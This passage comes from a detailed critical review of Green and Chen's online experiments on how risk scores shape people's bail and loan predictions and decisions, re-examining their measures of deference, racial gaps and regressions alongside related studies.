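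Deviation would be zero if participants copied the score, and would equal their original disagreement with it if they ignored it. A deviation gap is therefore what remains of an earlier disagreement, and does not by itself show that the score made anything worse. Green and Chen nevertheless count it among the "new forms of bias" that arose from people's interactions with the score.

The same formula makes double-counting harder to establish. A participant might think a prior conviction adds 10 points of risk when the tool adds 4. After moving halfway toward the score, they would add 7. Their predictions for defendants with convictions would still be above the score, but only because they started out giving convictions too much weight, which the score partly corrected. The regressions on influence are better evidence of double-counting. Participants moved further toward a high score when the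 defendant had more convictions, and moved less toward a low score when the defendant had missed court before. Someone who always gave the score the same weight would not produce that pattern.

### What the abstract claims

In the abstract of *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen write that the use of risk scores led to "higher risk predictions about black defendants" and to lower ones about white defendants. Taken literally, this describes how predictions changed overall for each group, but the paper does not report those changes. It does report that scores below the unaided average lowered predictions by 14 points for both races, and that scores above that average raised predictions for both.

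The net effect depends on how often the score was below or above the unaided average, which can be roughly estimated from the published averages. Scores below the unaided average were 25 points below it, and participants moved 14 points toward them, ending up 11 points above the score. Scores above the unaided average were 11 points above it, and participants ended up 3.5 points below the score for Black defendants and 4.7 points below it for white defendants. If the 112 defendants left out of the influence calculation were spread evenly by race, and predictions about them were close to the score and hardly changed, only one mix of cases produces the average deviations of +2.4 and −0.2 points.

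| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score below the unaided average (estimated share) | 35% | 22% |
| Average change in those cases | −14 points | −14 points |
| Score above the unaided average (estimated share) | 42% | 56% |
| Average change in those cases | +7.5 points | +6.3 points |
| Net change for the whole group (estimated) | −1.8 points | +0.4 points |

By this estimate, the score lowered predictions for Black defendants by nearly 2 points on average and barely changed those for white defendants. This is nearly the opposite of the abstract's literal meaning, though the result could be off by about a point because the inputs are rounded. The unequal influence still disadvantaged Black defendants. If participants had raised their predictions for Black defendants by only 6.3 points, as they did for white defendants, the average prediction for Black defendants would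 have been about half a point lower.

Seeing the score closed a similar share of the gap between unaided participants and the score alone for Black and white defendants. For Brier reward, the share was 58.7% for Black defendants and 59.7% for white defendants. For false positive rates, it was 39.3% and 39.5%. Participants who saw the score still had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants (18.3%) than for white defendants (9.0%). But predictions without the score, and the score alone, also had higher false positive rates for Black defendants, so most of that difference did not come from how people responded to the score.

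The wording is more careful elsewhere in the paper. Green and Chen hypothesized that participants would be "disproportionately likely" to raise predictions for Black defendants, which is a claim about the difference between groups, not the direction of the overall change. Their two-page summary, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), specifies that the influence gap appeared only when the score suggested a higher risk. The broader version has still spread. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), a paper about how the presentation of race affects judgments of defendants, describes the result simply as people with a tool being more likely to predict higher risk for Black defendants.

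### From online predictions to judges' decisions

Scores might influence judges less than they influenced these participants. Green and Chen cite research in which people with more expertise were less willing to take advice, and a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. The average influence of 0.61 may therefore overstate how much scores influence decisions in court. But the racial difference could be larger in court, because participants only read the word "black" or "white" in a description, whereas a judge may see the defendant's face and know their name.

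Participants also worked fast. Half finished in 12 minutes or less, which is under half a minute per defendant. Fogliato and colleagues timed each prediction in their own study and found a median of 10 seconds. Kentucky judges also decide within minutes, so speed alone does not make the results irrelevant. But a judge who uses the same tool for years may learn when to distrust it, and an experiment with 25 predictions per participant cannot capture that. This experiment also tested only one way of showing the score, and Green and Chen varied that in their next one.

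The false positive rates need particular caution because they depend on Green and Chen's 50% cut-off. When Fogliato and colleagues asked participants for both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, participants predicted another arrest in 26% of the cases they rated below 50%. The false positive rate was 49.2% based on the yes-or-no answers but 40.8% when the researchers applied a 50% cut-off to the probabilities. Green and Chen's figures may therefore understate how many defendants their participants would have wrongly called dangerous.

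Even a yes-or-no prediction differs from a decision about someone's freedom. Fogliato and colleagues found that Pennsylvania judges sentencing people for drug offenses incarcerated 68% of those with felony charges and 21% of those with misdemeanor charges, although the two groups' rearrest rates were nearly the same, at 47% and 45%. Sentencing is meant to punish as well as to prevent crime, so risk probably matters more at a bail hearing. But even there, a 1.4-point gap in predicted risk would change the outcome only for defendants close to the judge's threshold, and Green and Chen's participants never had to set a threshold.

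## Green and Chen's second experiment: six ways of presenting the score

In March 2019 Green and Chen tested whether presenting the score differently would help people use it better. They compared six arrangements, for loan decisions as well as bail decisions, and published the results in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

### Three standards

Green and Chen first set out what good use of an algorithm would look like:

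1. **Accuracy:** people should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it.
2. **Reliability:** people should be able to judge how accurate they and the algorithm are, and should rely on the algorithm more when it is more accurate.
3. **Fairness:** people's responses to the algorithm should not depend on race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

Reliability matters because an official who can't tell good scores from bad ones won't know which to overrule. The fairness standard covers only how people respond to the score, so someone who copied an unfair score every time would meet it.

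### The design

For the bail cases, Green and Chen used the same federal records as before and built a similar tool. For the loans, they trained a tool on 206,913 loans that the company Lending Club issued in 2015. This tool used seven facts, such as the applicant's income, credit score and interest rate. The loan records did not include race, so Green and Chen could test fairness only on the bail cases.

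Green and Chen picked 300 cases of each kind. To protect privacy, they used only defendants whose details matched those of at least two other people. In this sample, 39.9% of Black defendants and 21.3% of white defendants committed a violation, a much wider gap than in the first experiment.

Online participants, 1,156 for bail and 732 for loans, each predicted the outcomes of 40 cases, and their pay again depended on the Brier reward. Green and Chen assigned them at random to one of six conditions:

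- **No score:** participants saw only the description.
- **Score shown:** they also saw the score as a number.
- **Score pre-filled:** the answer form was already set to the score, and participants could change it.
- **Own estimate first:** participants made a prediction, then saw the score and predicted again.
- **Score with explanation:** participants also saw which facts had pushed the score notably up or down.
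- **Score with feedback:** after each prediction, participants learned what had actually happened.

### Accuracy under each condition

Green and Chen measured each condition's "gain", which is the share of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the score alone that the condition closed:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{S_t - S_B}{S_R - S_B}$$

Here $S_t$ is the average Brier reward in the condition, $S_B$ is the average without a score, and $S_R$ is the score's own average.

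| | Bail: reward | Bail: gain | Loans: reward | Loans: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Score with feedback | 0.751 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.46 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| Own estimate first | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.82 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

Participants did better with a pre-filled or explained score than with no score, but neither presentation differed significantly from simply showing the score. The pre-filled score was a mild default, since participants could change the number without giving a reason or risking blame. A judge who has to justify every departure from a score might respond differently.

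Green and Chen had hoped that explanations would stop people from counting facts twice. But a list of the facts that affected a score doesn't show whether the score is right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) similarly report that dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

Making an estimate before seeing the score raised the average reward only slightly compared with simply being shown the score, by 0.008 on bail (p = 0.041) and 0.011 on loans (p = 0.019). Neither p-value meets the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that researchers often use when comparing four alternatives with the same control. The conditions ranked similarly in both settings, which makes a chance result less likely. Still, a participant who answered 30% every time would have earned about 0.781 on the bail cases, almost exactly what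 people earned by estimating first. On loans, the same answer would have earned about 0.806, slightly less than estimating first.

### Why feedback hurt

Participants who received feedback began to predict 0% or 100% more often. After the first case, predictions of 0% became 1.8 times as common on bail and 2.8 times as common on loans. On bail, 42.9% of these participants matched the score on their first prediction, but an average of 26.4% did over the next 39.

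Predicting 0% or 100% earns less on average than predicting the defendant's actual risk. If ten defendants each have a 30% risk, someone who predicts 30% every time can expect an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for predicting 100% for three chosen at random and 0% for the rest. Learning the outcomes can obscure this, because each outcome is either yes or no. Someone who sees a score of 30% and then learns that the defendant stayed out of trouble may conclude that the right answer was 0%.

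This result is evidence against showing people one outcome at a time, but other kinds of training might work better. A court could tell judges how many of the last 100 defendants with a given score had missed court, which would make the meaning of a probability clearer. Green and Chen did not test that kind of feedback.

### Why estimating first helped

Most of the improvement appeared in participants' first estimates, before they saw the score for the case. On bail, people who never saw a score averaged 0.750, while participants' first estimates averaged 0.772 and rose to 0.782 after they saw the score. On loans, the corresponding figures were 0.757, 0.799 and 0.813. In both settings, the first estimates were nearly as accurate as predictions people made with the score in front of them.

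Green and Chen conclude that people learned from the scores to predict better on later cases. For bail, people's initial estimates improved over the 40 predictions, and for loans they improved sharply after the first prediction.

Noti and Chen reran this condition with the same 300 defendants while testing a system that gives advice only in selected cases. Participants earned 0.770, compared with 0.719 for people without advice and 0.802 for the score alone. Advice therefore closed about 0.6 of the gap between unaided people and the score, as before. There was weaker evidence that seeing the score trained people to make better estimates of their own. Their first estimates were at least as accurate as the score in 58.0% of cases, compared with 52.5% for people who never saw it, but they were not clearly closer to the actual outcomes.

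Participants may have learned mainly to imitate the score. The tool never gave a score of 0%, and people who saw its scores chose 0% in only 2.2% of their first estimates, compared with 10.5% for people who got no advice. Avoiding extremes can raise the average Brier reward even if a person gets no better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Avoiding 0% may also have made some predictions less accurate, because unaided predictions of 0% were more accurate than people's predictions in general.

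Fogliato and colleagues found no advantage in having people estimate before seeing the score. Participants' yes-or-no predictions were right 57.6% of the time when they estimated first and 57.4% when they saw the score from the start. The final estimates of people who saw the score from the start were 16.1 points away from it on average, compared with 13.3 for people who estimated first. This is the opposite of what psychologists would expect from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number seen first. But the score barely improved yes-or-no accuracy in this experiment, so the order could make little difference to accuracy.

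The order mattered more in an experiment with deliberately wrong advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge whether defendants in three criminal cases were guilty, with advice from a fictitious AI system that was wrong in the third case. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the advice were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first. The first group then saw the advice and could change their answers, and only 43.2% of their final answers were correct. The other group's final answers were correct 34.2% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant, so judging first did not clearly improve people's final judgments.

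A court could avoid that problem by keeping the two judgments separate. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and an algorithm judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. Across ten datasets, including Fogliato and colleagues' rearrest predictions, the procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the algorithm's advice. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, but an independent second person agreed with the algorithm in 71% of such cases. The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, which would be expensive for a busy court.

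### Judging the score's accuracy

No condition met the reliability standard. More confident participants never performed significantly better, and in two of the loan conditions they performed worse. Participants couldn't tell how accurate the tool had been on their own 40 cases. Among those who estimated first, people who had seen more accurate scores rated the tool as less accurate, on both bail and loans.

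Even participants who received feedback could not judge their own accuracy, whereas Fogliato and colleagues' participants could while they were getting feedback. This may be because the studies asked different questions. Fogliato and colleagues marked each yes-or-no prediction as right or wrong and asked people what share they had got right, so participants could keep count. Green and Chen's participants predicted probabilities, which are harder to tally because a prediction of 30% is never simply right or wrong.

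Green and Chen also tested whether people relied on the score more in cases where it was more accurate. They compared the score's influence on each prediction with the score's Brier reward on that case, running one test for each of five conditions in two settings. People relied more on more accurate scores in only one of the ten tests, loans with explanations (p = 0.006). In three of the bail conditions they relied more on less accurate scores, and there was no significant relationship in the other six tests.

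This is a harsh test, because a score's accuracy on a single case depends heavily on what the defendant later does, which nobody can know in advance. Low scores also do better on this measure on average, since a calibrated 10% score averages 0.91 and a calibrated 50% score 0.75. A participant who paid more attention to high scores could therefore appear to prefer inaccurate ones. The results undermine the assumption that people will notice when a particular score is wrong, but they don't show that the participants overlooked warning signs in the descriptions.

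### The racial gap and the change of baseline

When Green and Chen simply showed the score and it was higher than the average unaided prediction, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants (p = 0.001). That gap of 0.38 is wider than the 0.14 in the first experiment. The gap was also 0.38 when participants received feedback, but it was 0.07, or 81.5% smaller, when they made their own estimate before seeing the score. Influence was greater for Black defendants in all five conditions with a score, though the gap was not significant when Green and Chen pre-filled or explained the score.

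Green and Chen measured influence differently when participants estimated first, so the 81.5% fall may not mean that estimating first remedies unequal deference. They compared these participants' final predictions with their own first estimates, whereas in the other conditions they compared each prediction with the average prediction of people who never saw a score.

This change can shrink the gap in influence even if people behave no differently. Participants answered in steps of 10 points, and Green and Chen rounded the scores to the nearest 10, so a person's own estimate either matched the score or was at least 10 points from it. A group average could be as close as 5 points. Suppose final predictions for a Black and a white defendant differ by 2 points, and both started from the same baseline. The gap is 0.4 if the score was 5 points above that baseline and 0.2 if it was 10 points above.

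The new baseline can also hide some of the score's influence, because participants had already seen other scores when they made their first estimates. Suppose people who never see a score would rate two defendants at 30%, and the score for both is 40%. Participants who have learned from earlier scores might start at 34% for the Black defendant and 30% for the white defendant, then move halfway to the score, ending at 37% and 35%. The score's influence is 0.5 for both defendants when measured from these first estimates, but 0.7 for the Black defendant and 0.5 for the white defendant when measured from the unaided 30%. Green and Chen's measure would not detect such a difference, though there is no direct evidence that participants' first estimates shifted unequally by race.

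A person's own first estimate is the better baseline for detecting whether a gap exists, because chance differences between two groups of participants cannot distort it. The gap of 0.07 was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), and Noti and Chen found nearly the same gap in their rerun, with influence of 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.27 for white defendants (p < 0.02). When the score is 10 points above someone's first estimate, that gap means they raise their prediction by 0.8 points more, on average, for a Black defendant than for a white one. But both experiments used the same 300 defendants, so the result could depend on something peculiar to those cases.

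Fogliato and colleagues calculated influence with both kinds of baseline and found no significant racial gap with either. But they required a p-value below 0.001, so a gap with the p-value from Green and Chen's first experiment (0.02) would not have counted as significant. Their tool also used race as an input, unlike Green and Chen's.

Deviation allows a better comparison, because Green and Chen measured it the same way in every condition. The racial gap in average deviation was 2.3 points when they showed participants the score and 0.6 points when participants made their own estimate before seeing it. This supports estimating first. However, the gap also shrinks when people's predictions move closer to the score, whose own errors may differ by race.

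Noti and Chen found that people who estimated first and then saw the score made more accurate predictions than people who had no score, but their errors were less equal by race. To measure how much more harshly a set of predictions treated Black defendants, they combined two kinds of error, wrongly rating people high-risk and wrongly rating them low-risk. The result was 0.094 for people without advice and 0.152 for people who estimated first, and it was highest for the score alone. Some difference was likely, because violation rates in this sample differed so much by race.

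Estimating first may therefore reduce unequal deference, but the 81.5% figure is not a sound estimate of how much. Noti and Chen's rerun does not resolve this, because it had no condition in which people saw the score from the start. Green and Chen's own data could provide a fairer comparison, since all six groups judged the same 300 defendants. It would measure the final predictions of people who estimated first against the unaided averages that Green and Chen used for everyone else.

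## Green and Chen's third experiment: whether a score changes how much risk matters

Participants in the first two experiments only predicted what defendants or borrowers would do, but judges must also decide how much risk to accept. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen tested whether seeing a score also changes that decision.

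### Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it

Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 30% risk and still disagree about whether to jail them, because one judge cares more about liberty or about the defendant's job and family. Judges in Virginia, for instance, have often been lenient with young defendants whose scores were high. Later events can show whether a risk estimate was accurate, but not how much risk a court should accept.

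Green and Chen suspected that seeing a risk score would make people give risk more weight in their decisions. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves people's estimates of risk without changing how they weigh it against other values. If Green and Chen were right, a court that adopted a score would change its bail policy without anyone having chosen to.

Comparing decisions made with and without a score can't show whether the score changes how much risk matters to people. If they detain a defendant more often after seeing a score, they may think the defendant is more dangerous, or they may have become less willing to tolerate the same danger. An earlier sentencing experiment with judges had this limitation.

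### Separate people for predictions and decisions

Green and Chen ran the experiment online in May 2020 with 2,140 participants. Of these, 1,040 considered bail cases and 1,100 considered government home-improvement loans. In each setting, half saw a risk score, given as a probability with no recommendation, and half did not. Within each half, a quarter of the participants predicted risk for 40 cases, and the rest made yes-or-no decisions on 30.

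The bail task used 300 defendants from the same federal records as before, and the loan task used 300 home-improvement loans from Lending Club. Governments offer such loans to help low-income homeowners, though the borrowers in this sample had an average income of about $93,000. Before starting, participants read about considerations that compete with risk, such as a defendant's freedom or fair access to credit.

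For each decision, Green and Chen defined "perceived risk" as the average prediction that other participants had made about the same case under the same condition. Each average came from about 18 people. They didn't ask each person for both a prediction and a decision because estimating a risk makes people think about risk, even if they never see a score, and that could hide the effect Green and Chen were looking for.

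They then fitted this regression to the bail decisions, and an equivalent one to the loans:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{detain})}{1-P(\text{detain})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 (R \times S)$$

*R* is perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, and *S* is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 if not. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detention, which are the chance of detention divided by the chance of release. $\beta_1$ measures how steeply these log-odds rise with perceived risk when there is no score. $\beta_3$ measures how much steeper the rise is with a score, and $\beta_2$ measures how much the log-odds change with a score for a defendant with no perceived risk. The model also allows for some participants being harsher than others and some cases looking worse than others. If a score only changes people's estimates of risk, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ should both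 be zero.

### Bail: fewer detentions and a steeper response to risk

The score raised the average Brier reward for bail predictions from 0.72 to 0.75. Because 36% of these defendants committed a violation, someone who answered 40% every time would have earned more, 0.77.

Detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. Even the lower rate is high, because real courts had released all 300 defendants. The share of decisions that matched the outcome rose from 56.7% to 58.4%, and the false positive rate fell from 26.9% to 24.4%.

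The regression found a steeper response to risk. Without a score, each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82. With a score, it multiplied them by 2.39. The estimates for $\beta_0$ to $\beta_3$ were −2.74, 0.60, −1.14 and 0.27, so for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, the log-odds are

$$-2.74 + 0.60 \times 3 = -0.94 \quad \text{without the score}$$

$$(-2.74 - 1.14) + (0.60 + 0.27) \times 3 = -1.27 \quad \text{with it}$$

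These correspond to a 28% chance of detention without the score and 22% with it. At a perceived risk of 60%, the score raises the chance from 70% to 79%. The two chances are equal at a perceived risk of about 42%, so the score made participants more lenient with defendants they placed below that level and harsher with those they placed above it. In a court where most defendants seemed riskier than 42%, the same change would put more people in jail.

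### The observed racial gap

The average detention rate fell from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants and from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants, so the gap grew from 9.0 to 9.6 percentage points. However, Green and Chen report a larger increase in the gap, from 8.8 to 10.4 points, and do not explain the discrepancy in the paper or its appendix. They may have averaged over defendants for one pair of figures and over individual decisions for the other.

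Green and Chen also don't report a test of whether the gap changed. The published effect sizes imply that the two reductions, 2.8 and 2.2 points, differ by 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. Chance could easily produce a difference that large, or even the 1.6 points they report.

### Loans: lower perceived risk, but no fewer rejections

On loans, the score had a much larger effect on predictions. Average perceived risk fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, closer to the actual default rate of 15.3%, and the average Brier reward rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Although participants perceived less risk, they did not approve more loans. The rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change that was not statistically significant.

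In the loan regression, the slope relating perceived risk to rejection hardly changed, but the score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at any given level of perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. Green and Chen conclude that the score made participants more averse to risk in loan decisions and more sensitive to differences in risk in bail decisions. They don't know why the two settings differed.

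### Simulating a score that changes only the estimates

To measure the effect of this change in decisions, Green and Chen simulated a comparison group of people whose risk estimates had changed after seeing a score but who still decided as if they had not seen one. They fitted one model of how participants estimated risk and another of how they made decisions, each with and without the score. They then combined the model of estimates made with the score and the model of decisions made without it, and applied the result to 4,375 other defendants and 4,231 other borrowers.

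| Simulated result | Score changes estimates only | Score changes estimates and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bail: gap between Black and white detention rates | 5.6 points | 7.5 points |
| Bail: false positive rate | 27.4% | 24.2% |
| Bail: decisions that matched the outcome | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| Loans: rejected | 14.9% | 23.2% |
| Loans: false positive rate | 11.5% | 18.1% |
| Loans: decisions that matched the outcome | 75.6% | 70.7% |

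The abstract's two main figures, a 1.9-point increase in the racial gap in detention and an 8.3-point increase in loan rejections, come from this table. Neither is the observed difference between participants who saw a score and those who did not. The observed difference in loan rejections was 1 point. The other 7.3 points are approvals that the model predicts would have followed if participants had acted on their lower risk estimates the same way as before.

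Green and Chen attribute the wider racial gap to the extra weight participants put on risk, because Black defendants have higher average risk in these data. The first regression makes that explanation plausible. With a score, average perceived risk was 35.7% for white defendants and 40.7% for Black defendants. The steeper slope lowers the chance of detention by about 4 points at the white average and about 1 point at the Black average.

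But the simulation used a more complicated decision model, in which showing the score could also change how much race, age, gender and criminal record directly affected decisions. The 1.9 points therefore combine the effects of every change at the decision stage, and the simulation can't show how much comes from the change in the weight people gave to risk.

The p-values for the simulated differences, all below 0.001, are also weaker evidence than they look. Green and Chen fitted the models once and ran 1,000 rounds of simulated decisions. More rounds would make the p-values smaller without making the fitted models more reliable. Refitting the models on resampled participants and defendants in each round would be a better test.

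### Could noise explain the steeper slope?

The bail result depends on the borrowed estimates being equally good stand-ins with and without a score. This matters because, as Allison (1999) explains in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, anything unmeasured that affects the outcome flattens the slope in this type of regression. Two groups can therefore have different slopes just because one has more unmeasured variation.

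In Allison's example, each published article seemed to raise the odds of promotion by about 8% for male biochemists and 4% for female biochemists. Once Allison allowed for more unmeasured variation in women's careers, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Each average in Green and Chen's experiment rests on a small number of predictions, which adds noise but probably has little effect on the slope. When they ran a trial version twice, five months apart, the average predictions for the same 100 defendants had a correlation of 0.94. Removing all noise of that size would raise an odds ratio of 1.82 only to about 1.9, well short of 2.39.

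Disagreement between individuals could matter far more, because each person decides on bail using their own estimate, which may be far from the group's average. Predictions about the same case had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Showing everyone the same score should bring their estimates closer together, which could steepen the slope even if nobody gave risk more weight.

Imagine that every participant detains anyone they personally rate above 42%, whether or not they see a score. Their estimates vary around the group average with a standard deviation of 26 points without the score and 18 points with it, which averages out to the published 22. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the detention rates look much like those in Green and Chen's regression:

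| Average perceived risk | Example, no score | Example, with score | Regression, no score | Regression, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 25% | 28% | 22% |
| 60% | 76% | 84% | 70% | 79% |

Nobody in this example changes how they balance risk against liberty. The assumed fall in disagreement is plausible, since people who moved halfway from their own estimates to a shared score would halve their disagreement. But the actual problem is somewhat smaller than in the example, because the regression already accounts for some participants being harsher than others across all cases, so only disagreement that varies from case to case can flatten its slope.

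The loan results count against this explanation. Participants' loan predictions changed a lot when they saw the score, so they probably disagreed with each other less there too, yet the slope barely changed. Green and Chen could test the explanation directly by comparing the spread of predictions with and without the score, but they published only the combined figure.

### What the appendix rules out

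Green and Chen's appendix considers four other explanations, but not unequal noise. The closest is that the score made participants more confident in their estimates. Green and Chen reject this because participants who saw a score reported no more confidence, and because confidence could not explain higher rejection rates even for loans that seemed safe. They add that greater confidence would in any case make detention depend more on perceived risk. Greater agreement would too, but a court might welcome judges who agree more about who is risky even if it would object to judges who care less about liberty.

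Green and Chen also rule out the possibility that the score simply added randomness, since detention fell overall and changes in decisions were related to changes in predictions. The score may have changed how people saw the other considerations, such as the benefits of a loan. They think this is unlikely to have been large enough to explain the results, and say the practical effect would be similar if it were.

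Green and Chen's case is weaker against the fourth alternative, that people making decisions perceived the risks differently from people making predictions. Only the predictors earned a bonus for accuracy, so they had more reason to follow the score. Green and Chen reply that the score lowered predicted risk for 92.3% of loan applicants, but that almost half of those applicants became more likely to be rejected. They find it implausible that the same score lowered one group's estimates and raised the other's. But if the score had no effect on the deciders, chance alone would have raised the rejection rate for about half of the applicants.

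The deciders did respond somewhat to the score, because rejections fell more, or rose less, for applicants whose predicted risk fell most. Another explanation that fits both facts is that people may be poor at putting numbers on risk. Someone who is slightly worried about an applicant might write 40% without a score, but 25% after learning that the tool's scores are usually low. Their estimate would fall even though their opinion of the applicant and their decision stayed the same, which would appear in the regression as greater aversion to risk.

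Noise also weakens the paper's separate argument that decisions did not closely follow predictions from case to case. If the score lowered perceived risk by 10 points more for one defendant than for another, it lowered the first defendant's detention rate by only 2.3 points more. But each average prediction has a standard error of about 5 points, and the published figures imply that about three-quarters of the variance in the shifts in perceived risk was noise. Correcting for this noise would raise the 2.3 points to about 10.

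Participants' own answers don't show whether seeing a score changed how much risk mattered to them. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't. When Green and Chen asked participants to divide 100 points among four goals of bail, those who had seen a score gave 26.7 to freedom and those who hadn't gave 25.8, a difference that was not significant. Green and Chen infer that people did not notice the change in their own behavior, but participants might also have answered this way because their priorities had stayed the same.

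McLaughlin and Spiess model people as reluctant to overrule an algorithm, and this reluctance could also explain the bail result. It would raise detention for high scores and lower it for low ones, even if people's general concern about risk had not changed. It does not fit the loan result, because low scores should have led to more approvals.

Asking the same people for both a risk estimate and a decision would avoid borrowing estimates from other people. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists for both a probability of disease and a decision about follow-up for each X-ray, with and without an algorithm's prediction. They also used other radiologists' estimates of the same case to correct for noise in each radiologist's estimate. Green and Chen's concern that asking for an estimate draws attention to risk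 would still apply to bail, but a study could randomly assign some people to give both answers and others only a decision, and measure how much the extra question changes decisions.

The experiment is good evidence that better predictions need not lead to corresponding changes in decisions. On loans, the average prediction improved substantially, but the share of decisions that matched the outcome fell from 72.2% to 70.5%. The experiment is weaker evidence that a score makes people value safety more and liberty less.

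### Lower detention and a wider gap

If the observed averages are right, showing the score would keep 22 more Black defendants and 28 more white defendants out of jail per 1,000 defendants of each race. Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail would prefer to show the score, but someone who thinks courts should above all avoid widening racial inequality might not, because white defendants would benefit more.

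The change in the racial gap also depends on how it is measured. With the score, Black defendants' detention rate rose from 1.23 to 1.27 times that of white defendants, while their release rate hardly changed, from 0.853 to 0.850 times that of white defendants. Green and Chen don't report false positive rates by race, so their results can't show whether the score made errors less equal.

The trade-off in their simulation is harder than the phrase "exacerbated racial disparities" suggests. The change in how participants made decisions lowered the detention rate by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. Preventing that change would narrow the gap by 1.9 points, but only by jailing more people of both races, including more who would have committed no violation.

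Green and Chen's strongest objection is that legislators and voters can debate how much risk a court should accept, but nobody has debated a change that comes from the way a score affects judges, and few would notice it. Judges' decisions without a score also reflect values that voters never approved, so the objection is mainly a reason to measure detention by race before and after adopting a score. It is also a reason to compare the score with other reforms, such as the charge-based rule that closed the racial gap in the Center for Court Innovation's simulation.

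## Experiments by other researchers, with lay people and professionals

Green and Chen found that a high score influenced people more when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. But all their participants took part online, and their bail cases all came from the same federal records. Other researchers have looked for unequal deference using different cases and kinds of advice, and a few have tested judges and court staff. Their results are mixed, partly because they did not all test the same thing.

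### Biased advice and biased responses

Suppose a white defendant and a Black defendant each have a true risk of 30%, and a judge would estimate 30% for both without a score. Three things can happen when the judge sees a score.

| | Scores (white, Black) | Judge's final estimates (white, Black) |
|---|---|---|
| Following biased advice | 30%, 40% | 30%, 35% |
| Following fair advice unequally | 40%, 40% | 35%, 37% |
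| Correcting biased advice | 30%, 40% | 30%, 30% |

In the top row, the judge moves halfway toward every score, so the gap comes entirely from the tool. In the middle row, the tool treats the defendants alike, but the judge moves 50% of the way toward the score for the white defendant and 70% for the Black defendant. This is the unequal deference that Green and Chen reported. In the bottom row, the judge sees that the Black defendant's score is too high and rejects it.

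Correction is the hardest of these to demonstrate, because a judge who ignored every score would also end at 30% for both defendants. Researchers therefore have to show that people depart from biased advice more often than from fair advice.

### A system that decides when to show the score

In Green and Chen's second experiment, some participants made an estimate before seeing the score. Noti and Chen found that 36% of those first estimates were closer to the actual outcome than the score was. In 32% of those cases, seeing the score made the prediction worse. They therefore built a system that decides, case by case, whether to show the score.

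The participant first reads the description and makes an estimate. A second model then uses the description (without race or gender), the score and the participant's estimate to predict how likely the score is to be closer to the outcome than the estimate is. If that probability is above 42%, the participant sees the score and can revise the estimate. Otherwise the first estimate stands.

Noti and Chen trained this second model on the 6,250 unaided predictions from Green and Chen's first experiment. They expanded these to 81,058 by adding copies of the defendants with slightly different ages and simulating more predictions about them. The score had been more accurate a third of the time in the original data, so they chose the 42% cut-off to make the system show the score about that often.

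They then tested the system on 1,096 online participants, who each judged 50 of the 300 defendants from Green and Chen's second experiment.

| When participants saw the score | Share of cases | Brier reward | Influence | Racial error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.719 | – | 0.094 |
| At random | 25% | 0.755 | 0.77 | 0.102 |
| Always, after a first estimate | 100% | 0.770 | 0.32 | 0.152 |
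| When the system chose | 37% | 0.781 | 0.81 | 0.145 |
| Only when it was closer to the outcome | 39% | 0.825 | 0.79 | 0.138 |

The racial error gap measures how much harsher the predictions were for Black defendants, counting both false positives and false negatives. The last row shows an upper limit. Its method can't be used in practice because Noti and Chen looked up each outcome before deciding whether to show the score.

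The system chose correctly whether to show the score in 74.1% of cases, but never showing it to these participants would have been correct in 62.5% of cases. When the score was closer to the outcome, the system failed to show it about a third of the time.

Participants who used the system still predicted significantly better than those who always saw the score. They closed about three-quarters of the gap between unaided people and the score alone, while those who always saw the score closed about three-fifths. But they earned 0.781, which is what someone would earn by answering 30% every time, and this was below the 0.801 for the score alone.

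Noti and Chen nevertheless describe these participants as performing on par with the risk score, because they did better on a second measure, the linear score, which is 1 minus the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. Participants averaged 0.622 and the risk score about 0.60. However, the linear score is a poor guide to who predicts risk better. About two-thirds of these defendants committed no violation, so answering 0% for everyone would have earned about 0.67, which is higher than the results for the participants, the risk score and even the condition that used hindsight (0.653).

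The system's training has a related flaw. When a participant predicts 0%, that prediction is usually closer to the outcome than a well-calibrated low score, so the system learns not to show the score, even though the score would get a higher Brier reward on average. Training the system to maximize the Brier reward would avoid this.

### Equal deference without equal errors

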